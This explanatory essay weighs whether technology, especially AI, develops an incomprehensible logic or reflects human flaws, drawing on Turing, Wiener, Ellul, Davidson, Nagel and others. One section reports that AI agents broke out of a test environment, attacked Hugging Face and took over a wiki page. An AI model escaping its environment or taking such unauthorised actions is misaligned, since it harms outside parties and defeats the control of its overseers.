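# Whether technology will develop a logic beyond human comprehension, or reflects human flaws

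## The two claims and the terms they turn on

Since the first computers, people have made two rival claims about advanced technology, now mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). The incomprehensibility claim is that technical systems may come to work, or pursue aims, in ways people cannot understand. The reflection claim is that technology reproduces the values, choices and errors of the people who make and use it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has described advanced AI as an "alien mind". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI systems draw distinctions that people lack, takes up the phrase. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, by contrast, told New Humanist in 2024 that AI tools are "mathematical mirrors of our minds".

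Much of the apparent conflict between the two claims comes from the word "logic", which people use for at least three different things when they say technology has a logic of its own.

### Three senses of "logic"

Some writers use "logic" to mean the course of technical development across a whole society, including which inventions follow which and whether anyone could stop or redirect the sequence. The microbiologist René Dubos, whom *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) places among the pessimists of that period, had this in mind. He granted that technology cannot in theory escape human control, but thought that in practice it was following "an essentially independent course". Other writers mean the steps inside a single system that lead from its input to its output. Still others mean the aims a system pursues, that is, the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not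 anyone wrote them down.

An unchosen direction, untraceable workings and a misjudged aim can easily occur separately. An industry could drift in a direction that no firm chose even if every machine in it were easy to understand. A program whose workings nobody can trace may have an aim that anyone can state, such as winning at chess. And a ten-line program can have an aim that its author badly misjudged.

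Both claims can be true of the same system. Suppose a company trains a program on its managers' past hiring decisions, and the program picks up their prejudice against older applicants. The prejudice is familiar and human, but nobody at the company may be able to follow the calculation that produces it. The claims conflict only when people apply them to the same aspect of a system, and they conflict most sharply over its aims. If nobody could describe a system's aim in any human terms, the system could hardly have copied that aim from people.

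### What counts as understanding, and as reflection

"Cannot understand" also needs to be divided into degrees. One person, unaided, can work out perfect play at noughts and crosses. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but a team with drawings, instruments and enough time can explain any part of it. Other things are too hard for anyone to follow in practice, and there may be some that nobody could follow even in principle.

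The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an example of failure in practice. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took in a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, even given a thousand years. But Turing himself could read the program. How well people understand a system therefore depends partly on their access to it, and "nobody can understand this" often means that nobody can with the access they have.

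Pierucci and colleagues point out that most of what people call alien in AI falls short of the top grade, failure in principle. A system may exceed recognisable human abilities, have goals that its makers did not intend but that people can still describe, or produce ideas that no scientist was likely to have but that scientists understand once they see them. The stronger possibility is that a system contains a distinction for which no adequate human concept exists, and the paper treats whether any real AI system does as an open empirical question. Even then, researchers might be able to locate the corresponding pattern of activity, switch it on and off, and measure what changes, without being able to say what it stands for.

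Reflection also takes different forms. A system can copy, as when it repeats a false belief that is common in its training text. It can also distort. Suppose 60 per cent of the sentences about nurses in a collection of text use "she". A program that always chooses the most likely pronoun will write "she" every time, even if no writer in the collection believed that all nurses are women. Such a distortion has human causes but may still surprise everyone. People can also build their choices into a design without any copying, by deciding what the machine should count and what it should maximise. Evidence for one of these forms is not automatically evidence for the others.

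### How a language model is made

Both sides appeal to the way developers make current AI systems, most of which are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic that involve multiplying by the weights. It then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

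The initial stage, pretraining, consists of learning to predict a large body of mostly human text. At each point in the text, the training software looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token the writer actually used, and computes an error, usually −log *p*. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the error is about 0.7; if it gave one in a thousand, about 6.9. The software then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each one a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

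new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers choose the human-written text, the layout of the network, the measure of error and the step size, but nobody chooses the value of any weight or which representations form. The automatic adjustments determine both. A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks some feature of the input and affects what the network does.

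After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks, a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. If the reward depends only on the final result, training favours whatever written reasoning tends to precede good results. That reasoning may not resemble how a person would tackle the problem or fully describe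 the network's internal arithmetic.

People therefore contribute differently to the two stages of training. In pretraining, the target at each step is usually a word that a person chose. In reinforcement learning, people decide how results are scored and leave the method open. Turing experimented in a small way with a "child machine" that learned from rewards and punishments. He observed that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. By this measure, a single pass-or-fail mark on a thousand-step solution carries one bit, which gives almost no information about the individual steps. Turing's remedy was to give the machine orders in a language as well. Language models absorb a vast amount of language before reinforcement learning begins, which is a reason to expect their first attempts to look human.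 It is a weaker reason to expect the same of the methods that survive long training on scores alone.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The dispute is older than any learning machine. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, and added long notes of her own. In the last note she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. People had to supply the procedure, but they did not have to know the results in advance. Elsewhere in the notes she stressed that the Engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, so long as people knew the series of operations.

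Turing replied to Lovelace a century later. He agreed that nothing she had seen gave her reason to think a machine could learn. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any digital machine that did learn. He then took up a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", he wrote, mostly because he had been hasty and careless in calculating what they would do. People who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once.

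The gap widens with learning machines. Programmers in Turing's day aimed to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment of a computation. Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He also expected mistakes, since the results of learnt processes are not certain. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) interprets this fallibility as a by-product of learning from experience rather than a trick that a programmer writes in. If so, some of a machine's errors may not be any person's errors, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the reflection claim.

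Within ten years there was a real program to argue about. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one that played checkers (draughts) by looking several moves ahead and giving each position it reached a score of the form

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measured a feature of the board, and each *w* was a weight that set how much that feature counted. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes, Samuel crafted the features by hand, while the program adjusted the weights by playing itself. One version, A, changed its weights during play against another, B, which kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If A won, B took on A's weights; if not, the program changed A's weights at random and play resumed. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to beat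 the person who had written its program.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up this result in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article published in *Science* that May. Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, arguing that learning machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought people might well be able to understand any machine they could build "sooner or later", but perhaps not within years or even generations, and understanding is useless if it arrives after the damage. An off switch does not solve this, because an operator who cannot keep up with a machine may not know when to turn it off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but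 who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. In terms of the grades above, comprehension with tools and time does not help if the machine acts faster than the tools work.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts from the reply, in which he insisted that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

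Samuel was right about the aims of his own program, which came from him. He gave it the rules of the game, the list of features and the procedure for learning. He also had to give it what he called a sense of direction. The program could not find the quickest win in the middle of a game, so Samuel made it discount a position slightly for every move it lay in the future. This made it favor fast wins and slow defeats.

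Samuel's slogan still goes too far, as his own paper shows. The signs and relative weights of the features were, in his words, "unknown and unspecified", and the program worked out how much each feature should count. He could maintain that nothing new came out only by treating every consequence of a procedure as something its author had put in, a view Turing had refuted ten years earlier.

Wiener was right that writing the learning rule did not enable Samuel to foresee the program's play. But he overreached in concluding that such programs escape "the completely effective control" of their makers, at least if he meant to alarm anyone. Samuel could lose to his program and still control it, since he could inspect the weights and stop the machine whenever he liked. The program was also not a formidable opponent. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it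 at amateur level around the 1970s, and Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that an improved version still could not outplay the masters.

Wiener had to look elsewhere for examples of harm. Commanders might train a machine for nuclear war on a war game. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points even if the country did not survive. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he could not sell before he realized he should have stopped it. In both cases people choose the goal and the machine pursues it faithfully, which is how Samuel himself described machines. Samuel found it reassuring that the intentions were human, but Wiener thought the danger lay there, because people state their intentions badly and a fast machine leaves them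 no time to notice.

Wiener began with the reflection claim. Reviewing one of his papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) found still valid its conclusion that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel regretted the "almost paranoid obsession" with automation that he saw in Wiener's later work. But the later Wiener still held the reflection claim, and had added an argument about speed and understanding. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

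Samuel chose the checkers program's features himself, so every term in the score already meant something to a human player, and learning could only change how much each term counted. In a neural network, such as a language model, training also forms the features, and this difference weakens Samuel's side of the argument.

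## Whether technical development follows a course nobody chooses

Samuel and Wiener argued about single machines, but other writers have asked whether technology as a whole develops along a course that nobody chose and nobody can now change. The idea that it does is usually called technological determinism, but *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) separates two theories that go by that name. The first is that new devices determine how people live. The historian Lynn White, for example, traced feudalism to the stirrup, which kept a rider in the saddle while he swung a sword and so gave rulers a reason to support an expensive class of mounted warriors. The stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England, so it cannot have been enough to produce feudalism. The second theory is that devices develop by themselves or follow from scientific discoveries, and society only receives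 the results. Only this theory would give technical development a logic of its own. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject it, though they grant that technology matters to how people live together.

### Ellul on technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the idea its bleakest form in a 1954 book, published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency" for their time. This includes filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as assembly lines.

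In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) reconstructs Ellul's reasons for thinking that the most efficient method drives out the rest. Everyone favours health, comfort and liberty, and hardly anyone discusses what these consist of, so the only question left is how to get them. Once people can measure one method against another, comparing the figures settles that question too. In Ellul's view, a manager who adopts the method with the better figures makes no choice and is only "a device for recording effects and results", whose job a machine could do.

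Ellul also thought that technique breeds more technique. The more complex a manufacturing process becomes, the more capital and labour a company risks by launching it, so the company needs forecasting and planning, which are also techniques. The historian Thomas Hughes (1991), who rejects determinism, gives an example from ships in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the electric currents disturbed the magnetic compass. Gunners were also firing over longer distances, which magnified any error in the reading. Ships now needed a new kind of compass, though nobody had ordered iron hulls in order to get one. Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

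The weak point in Ellul's argument is the word "efficient". MacKenzie and Wajcman recall that in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Perhaps some steamboat was inevitable, but the same design did not work everywhere. Robert Fulton succeeded on the Hudson, but when he had much the same boats built for the Mississippi, with efficient low-pressure engines and long, narrow, deep hulls, they lasted only a few years. By 1818, broad, shallow boats with less efficient high-pressure engines had replaced them. The new engines were lighter, coped with muddy water, had power in reserve for strong currents and burned wood, which was cheap there. Hughes, who takes the story from the economic historian Louis Hunter, concludes that it is absurd to look for one best engineering solution regardless of place.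 Ellul could reply that the new boats were the efficient ones on the Mississippi, but somebody has to decide whether to count fuel, money or reliability before efficiency can be calculated.

### Winner on reverse adaptation

Winner is more careful than Ellul. He does not think the car literally drives itself, only that its relation to the driver is often not what people expect of a tool. They expect someone to start with an end in mind, choose a tool, use it, and judge the result by the original end. In large technical organisations, Winner often found the opposite order, which he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

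One of his examples is the American college entrance examination. A computer could score pencil marks in squares but not essays, so the examination did not require writing. Students spent much of their last school year practising what the test measured, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing. People had introduced the test to measure education, but it was changing what they meant by education.

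Winner describes five ways whole organisations do something similar. They control their markets, influence the politicians and agencies meant to regulate them, look for new missions when the old ones run out, stimulate the needs they serve, and announce crises that only their own growth can solve. After putting men on the moon, NASA needed another reason to keep its engineers together. American power companies spent millions advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis.

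One objection is that organisations and techniques do not want anything. *The Technological Infrastructure of Science* reports that the philosopher Joseph Pitt rejects Ellul's idea of technique as "independent of all human intervention" because it is reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. Pitt sees technology as "humanity at work". The objection is stronger against Ellul than against Winner, whose systems include people throughout. For example, people in aerospace firms want contracts, people in the cities where those firms employ workers want the firms to get them, and together, from these familiar motives, they can persuade a country that it needs an aircraft. Winner does not establish how often this happens, and examples chosen because they fit cannot show it. He admits that the patterns are not universal and predicts only that they will become more important as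 large systems spread.

### Hughes on momentum

Hughes offered a less dramatic reason why large systems are hard to redirect, which he called technological momentum. He introduced the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry and returned to it in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 book on electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarizes it along with his view that social pressures and constraints, as well as technical possibilities, determine how a technology develops. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg explains the mechanism in his essay *Momentum*. An airline industry needs airports that suit its planes, trained pilots and mechanics, and air traffic rules. As the system grows, its managers buy up suppliers and try to control whatever else might disrupt it. Its staff learn one way of doing things and stop exploring others, and customers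 adapt too. Once Americans had taken up private cars, they built distant suburbs and dismantled their trolley lines, and the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served well no longer existed. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice changes the surroundings so much that the rejected alternative is no longer available under the original conditions.

People can resist technological momentum if they accept the expense, and sometimes they do. Hughes compared the electricity supply of Chicago early in the twentieth century with that of London. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. London's supply was fragmented because a series of laws, beginning in 1882, kept it within the boundaries of local government, so that parishes and counties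 could regulate it or take it over. British engineers were as competent as any, and they protested that these boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Hughes concludes that political values shaped the technology. In London they plainly did, though Londoners paid high prices and used little electricity. The arrangement could last partly because London's utilities did not have to compete with Chicago's for customers.

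### A race between two developers

Many technologies do have rivals that can take their customers. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that firms in market competition have technical change "forced on them", because they cannot stand still and survive, and that war and the threat of war coerce states in the same way. This pressure best explains why technical development can feel inevitable, and a simple game shows how it works.

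Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to go slowly or to race. The table shows each developer's gain, with A's figure first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by going slowly and 2 by racing. So racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

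Both developers can read the table and predict the result, but neither can improve it alone, because a developer that slows down by itself falls from 2 to 1. Nobody wanted this outcome, but the process behind it is easy to understand, so it doesn't support the incomprehensibility claim. Such outcomes can also benefit other people, as when two bakers undercut each other and their customers pay less.

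An outside authority could change the result by changing the payoffs. Suppose it imposes a penalty *p* on any developer that races. If the other developer goes slowly, racing now yields 4 − *p* and going slowly yields 3. If the other developer races, racing yields 2 − *p* and going slowly yields 1. Any penalty above 1 makes going slowly the better choice in both cases.

Repetition can also discourage racing without an authority. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *q*, and that each developer goes slowly until the other races, then races in every later round. Going slowly throughout yields 3/(1 − *q*) on average. Racing at once yields 4 now and 2 in every later round, for an average total of 4 + 2*q*/(1 − *q*). Going slowly does at least as well if *q* is one half or more. The threat of retaliation works only if each developer can see what the other has done and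 winning a single race doesn't settle the matter permanently.

The prize may also be smaller than it looks. If the winner cannot control what it has built, racing alone might be worth 2.5, less than the 3 from going slowly together. Each developer then does best by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both go slowly and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

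Institutions largely determine the real payoffs, as MacKenzie and Wajcman show with the Soviet Union. Soviet factory managers were rewarded for meeting the current quarter's output target, so developing a new product was risky and gained them little. In 1965 reformers tied the rewards more closely to profit but left the official pricing system much as it was. The most profitable products were then old ones whose production costs had fallen well below their fixed prices, so the reform slowed innovation.

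### Noble and Feenberg on political choice

Competition pushes firms to change their methods but does not determine which ones they adopt. The German chemical company I. G. Farben and its predecessors used hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, then petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont made ammonia and wood alcohol by such processes but did not go on to petrol, so the last step did not follow automatically from the first two. MacKenzie and Wajcman, drawing on Hughes, attribute the difference mainly to the German state, which wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime.

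The historian David Noble took the case for choice much further in *Forces of Production* (1984), a study of how machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, were automated. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed a method called record-playback. A machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them. In the rival method, numerical control, programmers turned a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutting tool. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it from 1949 to 1959. According to notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the Air Force and MIT assumed that the programming would be trivial because they did not know how much unwritten skill the machinists had. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the early machines performed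 poorly and cost too much for small firms.

Industry adopted numerical control anyway. Noble argues that companies rejected equally promising methods because those methods left skilled workers, rather than managers and programmers, in control of production. If he is right, the machines' design reflects a social conflict that management won, and later engineers inherited the result as if it were a technical fact.

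Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. A reference article from EBSCO says numerical control succeeded partly because it gave managers more control, but also because it solved the problem of automating general-purpose machines. In an exchange of letters with the journalist James Fallows in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, objected that big aerospace plants like those Noble had studied held fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. He said most were in small workshops, where in his experience the new tools required more skill. Fallows admired Noble's history of how the machines were introduced, but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

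*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that between 1970 and 2010 the industries more exposed to computerised tools raised their output per worker and cut production jobs. Higher productivity is reason enough for firms to buy a machine, whatever their managers think of machinists. But it does not show that numerical control was the better choice in 1950, because nobody can know how record-playback would have developed with the same funding. Noble's evidence that managers cared about control is stronger than his case that this concern determined which design won. The paper also finds that union members escaped the job losses, so even after the design had won, its effects depended on who had bargaining power.

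Feenberg draws the general lesson that technology "is not fate but depends on our choices". His *Critical Theory of Technology* uses the term "technical code" for the features of a technology that reflect the prevailing values at the time of its design. On this view, a new political settlement can produce a different technology that works just as well. Yet Feenberg accepts Hughes's point about momentum and thinks even governments have trouble steering large systems once they have grown. He advises industrialising countries to choose early. French carmakers began over a century ago with small numbers of luxury and racing cars, and about a fifth of the French economy came to depend on the car. The advice is hard to follow because officials have the most freedom to choose when an industry is new, and at that stage they often cannot foresee what it will do.

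### Competition and choice in AI

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders and virtually every other influential American who discusses AI for describing it as an independent force, a determinist view that contradicts the prevailing one among scholars. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports on two OpenAI blog posts from September 2026 that contain evidence for both views.

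Much of what OpenAI described was deliberate. A year earlier it had set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month, and by its own measures it succeeded. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Noble would recognise a plan to automate skilled work by a set date as a choice. The company wrote that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", and it had paused some training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

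But the reasons given for continuing are closer to Ellul's account. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular. As in the story of the compass, one technical advance creates the need for another, and the need may be just as real. Winner was concerned that the organisation announcing a threat often holds most of the information about it. That concern applies here, because Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

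There are also early signs of momentum. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because agents now gave much of that help. The more a company reorganises around its agents, the more a pause will disrupt its work. OpenAI did not yet depend on agents entirely, since more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

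It is harder to tell whether AI developers are playing the racing game. Someone who hopes the whole industry will slow down, while his own company keeps training, is behaving as the table predicts, because he prefers slowing together (3) to everyone racing (2) but will not slow alone (1). But Pachocki's main argument for speed, as Kahn reports it, is defence, not the fear of losing to a rival, and one executive's words cannot reveal a company's payoffs. His warning that nobody can assume AI "adheres to human principles by default" also counts against the usual figures. If developers believed that the winner of a race might be unable to control the AI it built, racing alone would be worth less to them than going slowly together. They would then need assurance about each other more than punishment. If they do not believe it, each has a reason to defect from a voluntary slowdown, and only something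 like the mandatory, independently audited rules that Pachocki also favours would change the payoffs.

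## Whether anything could be beyond human comprehension in principle

In its strongest form, the incomprehensibility claim is that there are truths or concepts no person could grasp even with unlimited time, teaching and equipment. Two developers racing each other to an outcome neither wants is not an example, because a table with four cells can explain it. Long before language models, philosophers were arguing about whether there could be any such truths or concepts, and one influential view is that the idea makes no sense.

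### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Many writers have supposed that cultures, or scientists before and after a revolution in their field, organise experience through different "conceptual schemes". Two schemes might differ so much that the thoughts of one had no counterparts in the other. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, replied that nobody can make sense of such a difference. His argument against a completely alien scheme runs roughly like this:

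1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so a completely alien scheme would belong to speakers whose language we could not translate at all.
2. For their sentences to count as a scheme, most of what they accept would have to be true.
3. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only through translation into a language we know.
4. So we cannot make sense of a scheme that is largely true but untranslatable.

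Davidson's argument rests mainly on a link between truth and translation that he took from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski held that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence in it, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence, so no such statement can be written for a sentence that has no translation.

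Davidson also doubted that anyone could have evidence of an untranslatable language. To treat sounds as speech, an observer has to credit the speaker with many precise beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how to do that without translating the words. A chain of interpreters would not provide the evidence either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us he can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. We would have only his word that he is translating anything, and we would begin to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian.

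The argument is open to two objections. Tarski's test specifies how English speakers can state a theory of truth for a language, but it does not obviously limit which languages have true sentences in them. Observers could also have evidence that something is a language without being able to translate it. If Plutonians exchanged sounds and then built a working spacecraft together, most observers would conclude that the sounds carried information. Davidson could answer that these observers had begun to interpret the sounds as talk about spacecraft, but they might never be able to interpret more than that.

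Even if Davidson was right, an AI system could have some concepts that people lack without having a completely alien conceptual scheme. Davidson accepted that one language may have a simple term with no equivalent expression in another. He thought such gaps are intelligible because people can locate them against a background of successful translation. He added that when others seem to think differently from us, nothing forces us to say that their concepts differ rather than their opinions. If a friend calls a passing ketch a yawl, he may have misjudged the boat or he may use the word differently. A language model that writes fluent English provides a very large background of successful translation, against which people could locate such gaps.

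### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He opposed the view that whatever exists must be something people could conceive of, which he found "crazily self-important". Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, reconstructs the dispute. Nagel's own case comes to this:

1. People whose minds stayed for life at the level of a nine-year-old could not conceive of some truths that other adults understand.
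2. Those truths hold all the same.
3. Other beings might stand to us as we stand to those people.
4. So there may be truths that no human being could conceive of.

Nagel has to argue by analogy, because anyone who could give and understand an example of a truth beyond human comprehension would refute himself. The analogy is still good. If a philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds used Davidson's reasoning to conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding, he would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning would be sound when adults use it.

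Edward is not convinced, because Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski. He thinks Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, much as someone might answer a determinist by explaining why people believe in free will. That is a fair complaint about the book, but the argument is still flawed, even if Nagel did not find the flaw, because it leads to a false conclusion when nine-year-olds use it.

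A better objection to Nagel is to his claim that nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. In AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*, a reader objects that the children may lack only time and information. Someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain for sixty years and had good teachers might eventually understand the equations, though nobody has tested this.

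Edward gives an example that does not depend on missing concepts. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the winner could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate on the board. The child knows what kings and moves are and understands every word, but he cannot follow the explanation, and tests show that he never will. By analogy, every truth might be translatable into English, as Davidson thought, but some of the resulting English might be too complicated for any human to understand. Davidson can therefore accept that some truths are beyond us.

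Much of the difficulty in understanding neural networks is the same as in chess. Each step in the calculation is a multiplication, an addition or something nearly as simple that a schoolchild could do, but nobody can follow billions of these steps and see why they lead to a particular answer.

### McGinn on cognitive closure

The British philosopher Colin McGinn went further than Nagel by naming a truth that he thought humans could never reach. His *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought human minds did. Such a mind could never think of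 atoms, so it could not explain why water boils. It might still notice that boiling needed an explanation, and would then remain puzzled forever.

McGinn believes that people are in this position about consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must account for it, since the alternative is a miracle. But introspection shows us our experiences, not how they depend on the brain. He argues that we also could not understand a theory that explained how brains in general produce experience. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and we could not understand that explanation without knowing what echolocation is like for the bat, which we cannot know.

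John Locke thought that human ideas of matter were so tied to perception that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn, who uses Locke as an example, concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Physicists overcame the limits of perception with instruments and mathematics, which Locke had not allowed for. Someone who declares consciousness beyond human understanding today may be overlooking something similar.

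Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find a more specific mistake, which is to confuse being unable to produce a true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of one. McGinn concludes that people cannot attain a true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that the problem bewilders them. They might remain bewildered even after somebody had written down the right theory. Many physicists would describe quantum mechanics in these terms, and mathematicians would be in a similar position if they had a computer-checked proof that nobody could yet follow.

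Other philosophers share this bewilderment but draw a milder conclusion. Nagel (1998) describes his position as fairly close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", because he blames our present concepts, which people can replace. McGinn also argued from the view that the mind consists of specialised modules, but Diana Pérez finds this argument inconclusive. Cognitive closure is a coherent possibility, and monkeys are probably an example, but McGinn has not shown that any particular thing is beyond human comprehension.

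### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people could be closed to anything. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls them universal explainers, and his case draws on the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time.
2. A human brain, helped by pencil and paper, is a universal computer.
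3. Whatever happens in a cleverer mind when it understands something is a computation.
4. So people can understand anything that any other being can, given enough memory and time, and machines can supply both.

Working through a computation is different from understanding what it is about, even though the theory of universal computers is solid and a patient person can work through any program by hand. In the earlier example of the child and the chess position, if the losing player has at most 30 possible replies at each of his three turns, there are at most 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play to check. Given a list of the winner's answers, the child could check them all in a few months and be certain that the checkmate was unavoidable, but he might have no better idea of why the position was lost.

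John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his story of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but replies to Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle's critics answered that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself does not understand it.

An ordinary phone is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it explains nothing by itself. Deutsch agrees that the ability to explain depends on the program a computer runs. He thinks people have a program that can create any explanation, but no theorem about computers establishes that. His better evidence is historical. Brains that evolved to find food and avoid predators have worked out what makes the stars shine, and Locke's mistake about matter also supports Deutsch. However, a long run of successes does not rule out a limit that people have not reached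 yet.

Deutsch and Nagel also disagree less than it seems, because they count different beings as people. As Edward interprets Nagel, someone whose mental powers had improved dramatically would no longer be one of "us". Deutsch would still count someone with a vastly enlarged memory as a person. They could agree on exactly what that person understood and still disagree about whether humans could understand it.

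Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explore an even more generous standard for which concepts a human can have. They borrow Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that a notebook or phone can be part of its owner's mind if the owner constantly consults it and automatically trusts it. Someone who relied on an AI system in this way might then possess the system's concepts. This would do little to reassure anyone worried about control, because the part of the extended mind that had the concepts would be the machine they wanted to check.

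### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Deutsch sets aside limits of memory and time because technology can relax them. These limits can be severe. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that, for some theorems, the shortest proof in one system of axioms is enormously longer than the shortest proof in a stronger system.

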